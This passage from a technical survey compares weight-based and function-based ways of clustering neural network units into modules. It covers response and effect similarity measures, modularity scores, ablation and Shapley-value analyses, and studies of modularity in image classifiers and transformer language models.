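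The similarity between two units is large when their activations rise and fall together from one input to the next. Because the measure uses an absolute value, units whose activations always move in opposite directions also count as similar.

Input sensitivity is about small changes to a single input. If $x_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$, the derivative $\partial h_i/\partial x_p$ is the rate at which unit $i$'s activation changes as the pixel gets brighter. The measure multiplies the two units' derivatives, adds the products over all pixels, and averages over the inputs:

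$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

Input sensitivity is also a response measure, but it can disagree with covariance. A corner pixel that is black in every image contributes nothing to the covariance of two units, but it can still contribute to their input sensitivity, because the derivative measures how a unit would respond if the pixel changed.

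The other two measures concern effects. Output sensitivity uses the derivatives of the outputs $y_q$ with respect to the units, so two units are similar if raising either of them would move the same outputs:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{q}\frac{\partial y_q}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_q}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

The last measure uses the loss $L$, a number that is high when the network's answers are bad. It averages the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the two activations, which together form a matrix called the Hessian:

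$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

A second derivative of this kind is nonzero when unit $i$'s effect on the loss depends on the activation of unit $j$, so it measures interaction rather than similarity. Interaction and similarity tend to occur together because units that push the same output interact through the loss. Once one unit has pushed the output to its target, a push from the other overshoots. In a ReLU classifier with cross-entropy loss, the Hessian is a variant of output sensitivity. It compares how two units change the difference between the scores of each pair of classes, and it gives the most weight to pairs in which both classes get substantial probability.

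Lange and colleagues also used a normalized version of each measure, which makes eight in all:

$$\hat{S}_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}}$$

For covariance, normalizing gives the absolute value of the correlation. It prevents a few highly variable units from dominating the result. It also makes all four measures unaffected by rescaling ReLU units, which can change the best cut of a weight graph.

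In the first network with four hidden units, where both outputs equal $x_1 + x_2$, covariance and input sensitivity are nonzero only for the pairs 1–2 and 3–4. Output sensitivity is nonzero only for the pairs 1–3 and 2–4, as is the Hessian if the loss is squared error.

### The modularity score Q

To turn similarities into groups, Lange and colleagues treated them as the edges of a graph and looked for the partition with the highest modularity $Q$. They first set each unit's similarity to itself to zero and divided every entry by the total, so that the entries $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ add up to 1. If $a_i = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}$ is unit $i$'s share of the total, then

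$$Q = \sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} \left(\tilde{A}_{ij} - a_i a_j\right)$$

The first term is the share of similarity that falls inside groups. On its own, it would be highest with every unit in one group. The second term is the share expected by chance if each unit kept its total similarity but spread it over the other units in proportion to their totals.

Here is $Q$ for the four-unit network when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have equal variance.

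| Partition | $Q$ with response similarities | $Q$ with effect similarities |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2},{3,4} | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| {1,3},{2,4} | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four together | 0 | 0 |
| Every unit alone | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Finding the best partition of a large layer exactly is NP-complete, so Lange and colleagues used an approximate search with two steps.

1. Start with all the units in one group. Compute the leading eigenvector of the matrix with entries $\tilde{A}_{ij} - a_i a_j$, and split the group according to whether each unit's number in the eigenvector is positive or negative. Keep the split if it raises $Q$, then try to split the new groups in the same way.
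2. Pick a unit at random and compute $Q$ for every group it could join, including a new one. Choose among these moves at random, with a strong preference for those that give a high $Q$. Repeat many times and keep the best partition found.

The random choices in the second step sometimes lower $Q$ slightly, which helps the search escape partitions that no single move can improve. The search also determines the number of groups, whereas the spectral method for weight graphs needs that number in advance. The search rarely produced more than six groups for a layer of 64 units.

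The weak point is $Q$'s model of chance, which comes from random graph theory. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this model may not suit similarities between units, and they treat $Q$ as only a proxy for modular design.

### An experiment with 270 small networks

The main experiment used the MNIST digits. Each network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units, and ten outputs. Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks, nine for each of 30 settings of regularization (techniques that stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely). Nine settings varied an L2 penalty on the squares of the weights, seven varied an L1 penalty on their absolute values, and 14 varied the dropout rate from 5 to 70 per cent. Lange and colleagues discarded 21 networks with a test accuracy below 80 per cent, all of them at very strong regularization, and compared the remaining 249 with 500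 untrained networks. They computed all the similarities on test images.

They started with four predictions, and all four turned out to be wrong to some degree.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropout lowers $Q$ by spreading each function over many units | Dropout raised $Q$ more than either penalty did |
| An L2 penalty hardly changes $Q$ | It raised $Q$ |
| An L1 penalty raises $Q$ by thinning out the links between subnetworks | The effect was surprisingly weak and much like that of L2 |
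| All eight measures give similar results | Response and effect measures gave different groups |

The partitions generally agreed well within the response family and within the effect family, but little across the two (last row). Within a family, normalizing made little difference on average, and the choice between the family's two formulas made a moderate difference. The eight partitions in each comparison came from the same layer of the same network, so differences in training or architecture cannot explain the result.

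The partitions might also differ by accident, because many different partitions can have almost the same $Q$, as in the repeated runs of Louvain on GPT-2, and two searches might end at different ones. After an anonymous reviewer raised this point, Lange and colleagues added a test for it to the published version. They took the best partition for one measure, computed its $Q$ with the similarities from another measure, did the reverse, and averaged the two values. If the partitions differed only by accident, each would still score well on the other's similarities. In the four-unit network, this transfer score is −0.5 between response and effect, compared with 0.5 for each partition on its own similarities. In the trained networks, the transfer scores followed the same overall pattern as the comparison of memberships, so accidents of the search are unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

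#### What training changed

The gap between the response-based and effect-based partitions was already present in the untrained networks, and training slightly increased the agreement between them. Most of the agreement among the effect-based partitions was also present before training, but the response-based partitions came to agree with one another only through training.

The formulas probably explain this difference. An untrained network typically gives all ten classes nearly the same probability, which makes the Hessian almost proportional to output sensitivity, apart from changes that move every class score equally. The two effect measures therefore find similar groups. Covariance and input sensitivity have no such link, because random weights respond to all pixels alike, including those that rarely change. Training moves the weights towards patterns that occur in the images, and regularization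 can shrink what is left of the random weights. Consistent with this, the response-based partitions agreed little even after training when regularization of any kind was weak, but their agreement became very strong as regularization increased.

The two families also agreed moderately under a strong L1 penalty, but only when the effect measures were unnormalized. This may come from units that the penalty has almost switched off. Their responses and effects are both weak, so both kinds of measure can separate them from the other units, but normalizing scales the weak effects back up.

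The published version also covers wider networks, with two layers of 256 units, and deeper ones, with five layers of 64. Lange and colleagues trained 45 of each and analysed 100 untrained networks for each design. The same division between response and effect appeared in both. However, all these networks were fully connected and learned only MNIST. Lange and colleagues think the two kinds of grouping may align better in larger models and on tasks with more structure.

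#### Why dropout raised Q

$Q$ can rise because a layer divides into more groups or because the contrast between groups gets sharper. Dropout barely changed the number of groups, so the increase came from sharper contrast. For example, if 64 units form four groups of 16, with a similarity of 0.5 inside groups and 0.3 between them, $Q$ is about 0.09. If the similarities change to 0.8 and 0.2 and every unit stays in its group, $Q$ rises to about 0.31.

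Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes the units in a group behave like near-copies, perhaps so that a copy can supply the same information when one unit drops out. This redundancy has little to do with what people usually mean by a module, so $Q$ is not a measure of the division of labour. The redundancy may also help explain why Filan and colleagues found lower normalized cuts in networks trained with dropout.

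The effect was smaller in the wide networks. In the deep networks, dropout raised $Q$ most in the early layers when similarity was based on the units' responses, and most in the late layers when it was based on their effects. This difference suggests that the two kinds of similarity probably measure different properties.

#### The link to the weights

Lange and colleagues chose to study function because they assume that modular wiring is useful only as far as it supports distinct functions, and they point out that distinct functions often have to share information. They did not cluster the weight graph of any of these networks.

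But in the first and last hidden layers, some of these measures come close to comparing weights. For the last hidden layer, the derivative of an output with respect to a unit is the weight between them, so output sensitivity compares the units' outgoing weights and needs no data. For the first hidden layer, input sensitivity compares incoming weights and multiplies the result by the share of inputs on which both units are active. Grouping units by the similarity of their weights may therefore give something close to a response-based or an effect-based partition, depending on the layer and on which weights are compared.

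### Grouping units by task

When a network performs several tasks, we can describe each unit by the tasks in which it takes part. Neuroscientists did this with recurrent networks of 256 units that they had trained on 20 short tasks modelled on experiments with animals. In some tasks the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus or in the opposite direction, and in others it had to remember a stimulus through a delay. For each unit $i$ and task $A$, they computed the task variance,

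$$\text{TV}_i(A) = \left\langle \text{Var}_j\left[r_i(j,t)\right] \right\rangle_t$$

where $r_i(j,t)$ is the unit's activity at time $t$ under stimulus condition $j$. The formula takes the variance over the conditions at each moment and then averages over time. It shows how much the unit's activity depends on the stimulus during the task, but not what the activity represents, so two units that prefer opposite directions can have the same task variance.

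They divided each unit's 20 values by the largest one and clustered the resulting lists with k-means. One network they examined closely had about 15 groups, each involved in its own subset of the tasks. Units in the same group could have quite different incoming and outgoing weights because they preferred different stimuli. Clustering the same units by their weights could therefore have split these groups.

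Task variance measures responses, so the neuroscientists also tested the groups' effects. They removed one group at a time by setting all its outgoing weights to zero, then measured performance on every task. In two of the tasks, the network received two types of stimuli and had to base its decision on one type and ignore the other. One group of units took part mainly in the first of these tasks, another mainly in the second, and a third about equally in both. Without the first task's group, the network could no longer do that task, but its performance on the others was intact. Removing the second task's group likewise disabled only the second task. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is good evidence that two jobs rely on separate parts. Removing the shared group harmed performance on all the decision tasks.

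Groups like these don't always form. Across 256 networks with different settings, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its activation mattered most. More than 80 per cent of the networks with ReLU or a smooth version of it had more than five groups. About 80 per cent of those whose activations level off at high inputs had only two, the minimum the method allowed. A network can also separate tasks along directions that combine the activity of many units, which grouping single units would not reveal.

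Later experiments combine clustering and removal in similar ways. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, removing one group of units affected performance only on tasks with a delayed response. In two memory tasks, the removal disrupted the network's dynamics during the response but not during the stimulus. A list of losses per task would not show this difference in timing.

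The choice of test matters too. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* describes networks of 256 neurons that communicate through brief pulses. The experimenters removed each group in turn, which tests whether the network needs it, and then ran the network with only that group active, which tests whether the group is enough by itself. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports both the share of trials that the network completed after each removal and its accuracy on those trials. Removing a group might change one of these scores a great deal and the other hardly at all.

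A unit's ablation profile lists how much performance the network loses on each task or class when that unit is ablated. In a digit classifier, for example, the profile could consist of the accuracy lost on each of the ten digits. Grouping units with similar profiles gives an effect-based partition. The experiment with 20 tasks instead grouped units by their responses and then ablated whole groups. That is a fair test of whether a response-based group matters for a task, but it doesn't show whether grouping the units by their individual ablation profiles would have produced the same groups.

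### When units back each other up

Ablating units one at a time can give very misleading profiles if some units can stand in for others. Suppose an intact network scores 100 points, with 60 from a job that either unit A or unit B can do alone and 40 from a job that only unit C can do. Unit D does nothing.

| Unit | Points lost when only this unit is ablated | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
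| B | 0 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 40 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either A or B alone causes no loss because the other still performs the same function, but ablating both causes a loss of 60 points. The losses from single ablations add up to only 40 of the 100 points. Clustering the units by these single-ablation losses would group A and B with the useless unit D. Dropout encourages this kind of redundancy, so single ablations are likely to be especially unreliable in networks trained with it.

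The opposite error occurs when a job requires both A and B. Ablating either one then lowers the score by the full 60 points, and the losses add up to more than the network's whole score.

The Shapley value corrects both errors. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory as a fair way to divide what a group of players achieve together. Imagine adding the units to an empty network one at a time, in random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when it joins:

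$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{R}\left[v\left(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\right) - v\left(S_i(R)\right)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the outcome that a set of units produces, $R$ is one of the $N!$ possible orders, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that come before unit $i$ in that order. Unit A comes before B in half of the orders, where it adds 60 points. In the other half, B is already there and A adds nothing, so A's value is the average, 30. The units' values always add up to the difference in outcome between the intact network and the empty one.

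Calculating Shapley values takes far more computing than ablating each unit once. Even 36 units can be ordered in about $4 \times 10^{41}$ ways, so researchers estimate the average from a random sample of orders. The averaging also loses information. Units A and B get 30 points each whether they can replace each other, are both needed for the job, or each do half of it independently. A Shapley value shows how much a unit contributes on average, but researchers still need the joint ablations to find out which units back each other up.

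### Activity and contribution in an echo state network

In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) used Shapley values to test how much a unit's activity reveals about its contribution. They treated the output signal as the outcome, so each unit's contribution is a signal that changes over time, and the contributions add up to the output.

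In the first experiment, a single artificial neuron received 30 sine waves as input. When the neuron added them, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. When it doubled the sum, each contribution doubled. When it passed the sum through the hyperbolic tangent, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, each contribution was distorted in a way that depended on all the other waves.

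A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a neuron computes $\tanh(a+b)$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, then $a$ contributes all of the output, about 0.76. If $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the output is about 0.995, and the Shapley value of $a$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(1) + \tanh(3) - \tanh(2)\right] \approx 0.40$$

The activity $a$ is the same in both cases, but its contribution falls by almost half, so recording $a$ alone cannot show the change.

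Fakhar and colleagues then studied an echo state network, a recurrent network whose internal weights stay at their random starting values. Training changes only the readout weights, which combine the units' activities into an output. Their network had 36 units and learned to continue a chaotic signal, one that follows a fixed rule but is hard to predict far ahead. Its mean squared error was 0.0049.

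Many units' contributions to the output were quite different from their activity. Unit 32 was nearly silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. Activity and contribution were positively correlated for some units, negatively correlated for others and uncorrelated for still others. Fakhar and colleagues compared the unit with the largest positive correlation, the unit with the largest negative correlation and a unit with no correlation. The three had very similar activities but far more diverse contributions. Grouping by responses would probably put these units together, while grouping by effects might well separate them.

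The readout weights explain part of the gap. The unit with the largest readout weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contribution, and the unit with the smallest weight had the reverse. This pattern held in 50 repetitions with different random seeds. It is not very surprising, since multiplying a small signal by a large weight makes it large, and a normalized measure would remove the difference in scale. The negative correlations are stronger evidence of a gap because correlation does not depend on scale.

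The contributions also depend on the method, because Fakhar and colleagues retrained the readout weights after each ablation to keep the network stable. Their values therefore describe what a unit adds to a network that can adjust to its absence, which may differ from what it adds to one that can't. They found a similar gap in a second echo state network, which had 100 units and produced waves of a requested frequency. But both networks are small and have random internal wiring. They also did not cluster the units, so the study gives a reason to expect different partitions but does not measure the difference.

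### Contributions in larger networks

Thousands of joint ablations are practical for 36 units but not for a large image classifier. Two methods from 2026 estimate contributions from derivatives instead. They start from a baseline input, such as a blank image, and change it gradually into the real one. If $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, the contribution of hidden unit $i$ to an output $y$ is

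$$C_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{d h_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The first factor is how much the unit's response affects the output at each point along the way, and the second is how much the unit responds there. The contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the total change in the output.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues measured how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the score of the network's top-ranked class on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In every layer they analysed, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were. Many channels were active on an image but contributed little to the score.

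They then looked for channels that contribute together, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each image's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns, which they call modes. They did the same with activations. The two kinds of mode explained similar shares of the variance in their data, 85 and 84 per cent, but the contribution modes matched the image classes more closely, especially in the middle layers.

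This comparison somewhat favours contributions, because they are measured for the top-ranked class and so already include information about the network's answer. Ablation is a better test. To disable the class "black widow", Melander and colleagues removed 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two modes that matched the class best. Accuracy fell sharply on black widows but hardly changed on other classes. Across classes, they had to remove fewer channels to disable a class when they chose them by contribution rather than by activation. Choosing by contribution also worked better in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, although ablation was less effective there overall.

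One channel can belong to several modes, so the modes don't partition the channels. And a method based on contributions doesn't always group units by their effects. In the four-unit network, suppose we measure contributions to the sum of the two outputs. Units 1 and 2 then both contribute $x_1$, and units 3 and 4 both contribute $x_2$, so we get the response partition {1,2},{3,4} again. We get {1,3},{2,4} only if we list the contributions to $y_1$ and $y_2$ separately. Melander and colleagues used one target per image because separate values for all 1,000 classes would have made the data unmanageable. But their target changes with the predicted class, so it keeps more information about which outputs a channel affects than a fixed sum would.

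A contribution near zero can also be misleading, because strong effects can cancel out. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) divide a unit's contribution further, into the contributions of all the paths that run through it from input to output. In a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, they examined a first-layer neuron that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. Many of the 16,384 paths from this neuron to the output for 3 were strong, but those that raised the score almost exactly balanced those that lowered it.

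Liu and colleagues chose this neuron because its activity and its contribution were poorly matched, so the example doesn't show how common such cancellation is. It does show that a contribution of zero can have several causes. The unit may be inactive, later layers may not use its output, or its effects may cancel out. With ablation, other units may also compensate for the removed one. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which this often happened when one attention head was removed, so that a head with a large direct contribution seemed to have almost no effect. Grouping units by net effect alone would put all these units together.

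## Weight clusters and functional clusters of neurons compared

Researchers can compare wiring with function by clustering the same units twice, once by their weights and once by what they do. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* describes such a comparison for six types of image classifier, from MLPs trained on handwritten digits to large convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The units are neurons in the MLPs and channels in the convolutional networks.

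The researchers built two graphs for each network and ran the same spectral clustering on both. In one graph, the edges were the sizes of the weights. In the other, the edge between two units was the Spearman correlation between their activations on validation images, squared to remove the sign. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it is high whenever one activation steadily rises with the other, even if the relationship isn't a straight line. The researchers used activations from before the ReLU because they expected the size of a negative total to carry information that the ReLU removes.

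The weight graph links only units in neighbouring layers, while the correlation graph also links units within a layer and across distant layers. The researchers clustered each graph across the whole network and also one layer at a time, using 16 groups for the smaller networks and 32 for the ImageNet networks. When a group spanned several layers, they tested its members in each layer separately.

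### Testing the groups against random ones

For each group, the researchers drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, then ran two main tests. In the ablation test, they set all the weights into and out of the group to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. In the feature visualization test, they adjusted the pixels of an image until the group's units responded as strongly as possible, and recorded the total size of the responses. A high total means a single image can activate the whole group, which suggests the group's units detect related things.

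They summarised each test in two ways. The Fisher statistic uses the rank of each group among the 20. If $p_i$ is the rank of group $i$ as a fraction, with low values for the best groups, then

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

$F$ averages 0.98 for groups that are no better than random ones, and would be about 3.7 if every group did better than all 19 random groups it was compared with. The effect measure is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is a group's result and $\mu$ is the average result of its random comparison groups. It is 1 when the groups do not differ from the random ones. A few outstanding groups can raise $F$ even if the typical group is worse than random, so $F$ and the effect measure sometimes lead to opposite conclusions.

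Here are the results for the clusters made from whole networks. The figures for the first three types of network are averages over five networks.

| Network and data | Edges | Ablation, $F$ | Ablation, effect | Visualization, $F$ | Visualization, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| | Correlations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
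| | Correlations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| | Correlations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| | Correlations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | – | – | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| | Correlations | – | – | 1.87 | 1.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |
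| | Correlations | 1.30 | 0.98 | – | – |

Every value of $F$ in the table is significantly above chance except the two visualization results for the small convolutional networks. On the ablation test, the weight clusters had the higher $F$ in four of the five types of network. That lead is not very robust, because when the researchers clustered one layer at a time, the correlation clusters had the higher $F$ in VGG on CIFAR-10 (1.56 against 1.15) and about the same $F$ in ResNet-18 (1.31 against 1.29). Overall, the researchers saw "no clear difference" between the two kinds of clustering, which surprised them because the weight graph contains no information about how the network behaves when it runs.

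VGG on CIFAR-10 is the clear exception. Its correlation clusters responded to their best image roughly twice as strongly as random groups did (an effect measure of 1.33), while its weight clusters responded about a quarter less strongly than random groups (0.87). The gap was even wider for clusters made one layer at a time, with an $F$ of 2.67 for correlations and 1.00 for weights. It also remained with 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16.

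Part of this gap may be built into the test. Correlation clustering groups units that respond to the same images, and the visualization score then measures whether one image can make them all respond. If this were the whole explanation, correlation clusters should have had a similar advantage in every network, but in VGG-16 and VGG-19 the two kinds of cluster scored about the same.

The researchers got the opposite result in VGG on CIFAR-10 when they measured how unevenly ablating a group damaged the different classes. The weight clusters had an $F$ of 2.12 and the correlation clusters 0.97. Ablating the average weight cluster damaged the classes more evenly than ablating a random group (the effect measure was 0.41), so the high $F$ must come from a minority of clusters that mattered much more for some classes than for others. In the other types of network, neither kind of cluster stood out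 on this test.

### What a tie in quality leaves open

If the two methods had found the same groups, the groups would have had the same scores, apart from chance variation in the random groups used for comparison. The scores differ greatly for VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the weight and correlation partitions of those networks are different, but the scores don't measure how different they are.

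The reverse inference doesn't work, as the four-unit network showed, and testing the groups against random ones doesn't change that. Suppose 16 neurons form a grid of four rows and four columns, and the network loses accuracy if a whole row or a whole column is missing, but not otherwise. One method groups the neurons by row and another by column. Only 8 of the 1,820 possible groups of four neurons are a complete row or column, so removing a random group almost never lowers accuracy. Both methods would get an $F$ close to the maximum of 3.7. Yet no two neurons are together in both partitions, and the adjusted Rand index is −0.25.

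*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* compares the partitions only by quality. Neither its main text nor its appendix reports an overlap score, which would show how much the partitions of the real networks have in common.

The paper does include one informal sign of agreement. The researchers trained MLPs to add two digits shown side by side, then clustered the first hidden layer by weights and by correlations. Almost all the clusters of both kinds responded mainly to one half of the image, and did so more clearly than random groups. If every cluster responds to only one half, the two partitions must agree on which neurons respond to the left digit and which to the right, although they may divide each half differently. The researchers offer this only as an illustration. The task has an obvious division into parts, and only the first layer's weights connect directly to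 the pixels.

Redundancy could also produce agreement. Two neurons that are near-copies have similar weights and activations, so both methods will probably group them. Such agreement wouldn't reveal any division of labour. The researchers doubt that redundancy explains all their results, because clustering by correlation should find copies more easily, yet it wasn't reliably better. They also cite networks trained without dropout or a weight penalty, which should contain fewer copies. However, their appendix prints the same figures for the ablation and visualization tests of those networks, probably because of a copying error, so this second argument is hard to check.

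### Two ways to split the neurons of a language model

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared weight-based and activity-based groupings of the feed-forward neurons in T5-Large, a language model with 700 million parameters. Feed-forward layers hold nearly two thirds of the parameters in models of this kind. After the model was trained on a particular task, 90 per cent of inputs activated less than 5 per cent of the feed-forward neurons. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided each layer's 4,096 neurons into 128 "experts" of 32 neurons each, so that the model could save computation by running only the experts needed for a given input.

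They made the division in two ways:

- The weight split applies k-means to the neurons' incoming weights, with the added condition that all groups have the same size. It looks for similar connections rather than strong ones.
- The co-activation split links two neurons by the product of their activations, added up over all the training inputs on which both are active. It then divides the graph into equal groups while cutting as little of this total as possible.

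There is a mathematical reason to expect the two splits to be similar. Before the bias and the ReLU, neuron $i$ computes $w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is its list of incoming weights and $x$ is the input to the layer. The covariance between the totals of two neurons is

$$\text{Cov}(w_i \cdot x,\; w_j \cdot x) = w_i^{\top}\,\Sigma\, w_j$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If the inputs were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the covariance would be proportional to $w_i \cdot w_j$, and neurons with similar weights would always rise and fall together. The inputs to a layer of a trained network are usually correlated, which leaves room for the splits to differ.

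Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on three tasks with only 20 per cent of the neurons running. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), judging how two sentences relate logically (MNLI), and answering questions about a text (RACE). They also varied how the model chose its experts. The ideal method picks the experts with the largest total activation, which requires running all of them first. A learned router is a small network that predicts those totals. The simplest router compares the input with the average incoming weights of each expert.

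| Choice of experts | Split | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons running | None | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Ideal | Random | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| | Weights | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| | Co-activation | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Learned router | Random | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| | Weights | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| | Co-activation | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Average weights | Random | 90.3 | 75.9 | 56.7 |
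| | Weights | 86.7 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| | Co-activation | 92.2 | 81.4 | 71.0 |

With a learned router, the weight split and the co-activation split were within half a point of each other in accuracy on every task, and both beat the random split by 1.3 to 4 points. This is good evidence that the incoming weights contain much of the information about which neurons are active together. But accuracy is not a sensitive test of a grouping, because even a random split came within about two points of the full model with the ideal choice of experts.

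With the simplest router, however, the co-activation split beat the weight split by 15 points on MNLI, and the weight split did worse than random groups on two of the three tasks. Identical groups would have given the same accuracy, so the two splits must differ in a way that a good router can make up for. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many neurons or pairs of neurons the splits share, so this result too compares only how well the splits perform.

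The weight split is evidently good enough for saving computation, since Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2023) used it in a later method of the same kind, in *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*. They also had to handle the gated layers of newer language models, in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, and one set, the gate, controls how much of the other's result gets through. They clustered these neurons by the gate's weights alone. So even a method that uses only incoming weights can involve choosing which ones to compare.

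### Do neurons with the same function share a cluster?

Another approach is to pick out the neurons most closely associated with some function and check whether they are in the same clusters. This compares memberships only partially, because the selected neurons don't form a partition, since a neuron can be selected for several functions or for none.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, took this approach with T5. They used 576 yes-or-no problems, of which 529 were about which of two meanings a word has in a sentence, 39 were about whether a stated fact is true, and 8 came from standard language tasks. For each problem, they measured how well each neuron's highest activation in a text predicted the answer, and they selected the best 1 per cent of neurons in each layer. They divided each layer into 16 experts and called an expert functional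 if it contained significantly more of the selected neurons than expected by chance.

| T5 network and grouping | Word meanings | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, clustered experts | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

The random groups in the middle row are the baseline. A quarter of them counted as functional for word meanings because many of the word-meaning problems select the same neurons, so a random group that contains a few of these neurons passes the test. Clustering raised the share only from 25 to 34 per cent for word meanings, but from less than 1 to 12 per cent for tasks. The functional experts for tasks also contained 3.3 times as many selected neurons as an even spread would give.

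Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on Switch Transformer, a model built with experts from the start. They found that 21.9 per cent of its experts were functional for tasks, compared with 0.3 per cent of random groups of its neurons. So neurons that do well on the same problems gather in the same experts, whether the experts were built in or found by clustering after training.

It is unclear how far this supports a link between wiring and function. Zhang and colleagues write that they divided T5 with the MoEfication method, but they don't specify which of its two splits they used. If they used the co-activation split, the result connects one measure of response with another and is not evidence about weights. The study also lacks a baseline, because it tested random groups in an untrained network but not clustered ones. Neurons with similar weights or activations will tend to predict the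 same answers in any network, so clustering could concentrate the selected neurons to some extent without any training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effects of the groups by adding noise to the activations, this time with 96 smaller experts per layer. Disturbing the most predictive 10 per cent of the experts in the last four layers, about 3 per cent of all the experts in the model, reduced average accuracy to about the level of guessing. Once the disturbed share was above 6 per cent, disturbing whole experts did more harm than disturbing the same number of neurons chosen for their individual scores. They conclude that the neurons in an expert work together. Redundancy could produce the same result, because disturbing neurons chosen one by one may leave others that do the same job undisturbed. Either way, the clusters provide information about effects that the responses of single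 neurons don't.

To see when this structure appears, they trained T5 from scratch and applied the final clusters to earlier stages of training. The ranking of experts on each problem was largely settled after about 15 per cent of the training, while the ranking of single neurons took about 75 per cent. The rankings of random groups of neurons also settled more slowly than those of the experts, so the experts' rankings did not settle early only because an average over many neurons is steadier than a single neuron.

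#### The test with untrained networks

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) studied a vision transformer and Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They clustered the neurons in each feed-forward layer by their incoming weights, into 96 equal-sized groups for the vision model and 128 for Mistral. They did the same in one randomly initialized copy of each model, which provides the baseline that the T5 study lacks.

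They then selected neurons for particular kinds of data, such as images of people or texts about biology, by comparing each neuron's average activity on that data with its average activity on a broad reference set. They used ablation only to decide how many neurons to select, based on how many they had to remove to cause a chosen drop in accuracy. On average, they selected 12.5 per cent of the neurons in the vision model and 3.4 per cent in Mistral.

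To measure how concentrated the selected neurons are in a few clusters, Pochinkov and colleagues sorted the clusters by how many selected neurons each contained and plotted the running total. The area under this curve is 0.5 if the selected neurons are spread evenly and 1 if they are all in one cluster. Some clusters always get more than their share by chance, so an area above 0.5 does not by itself indicate structure. In a layer of 3,072 neurons with 96 clusters, a random eighth of the neurons would give an area of about 0.63.

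The selected neurons were more concentrated in the trained models than in the untrained ones. The match with the weight clusters was strongest in the early layers of the vision model, while in Mistral it was stronger in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the correspondence as "clear but incomplete", which seems fair. Since the untrained models went through the same clustering and selection, the difference must come from training. But the study used only one untrained copy of each model, and the researchers acknowledge that their analysis needs more rigorous statistics.

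The results also show the limits of selecting neurons by activity. The neurons selected for different classes of image overlapped in quite similar patterns in the trained and untrained vision models, so some of the overlap must come from similarities in the images rather than from anything the model learned.

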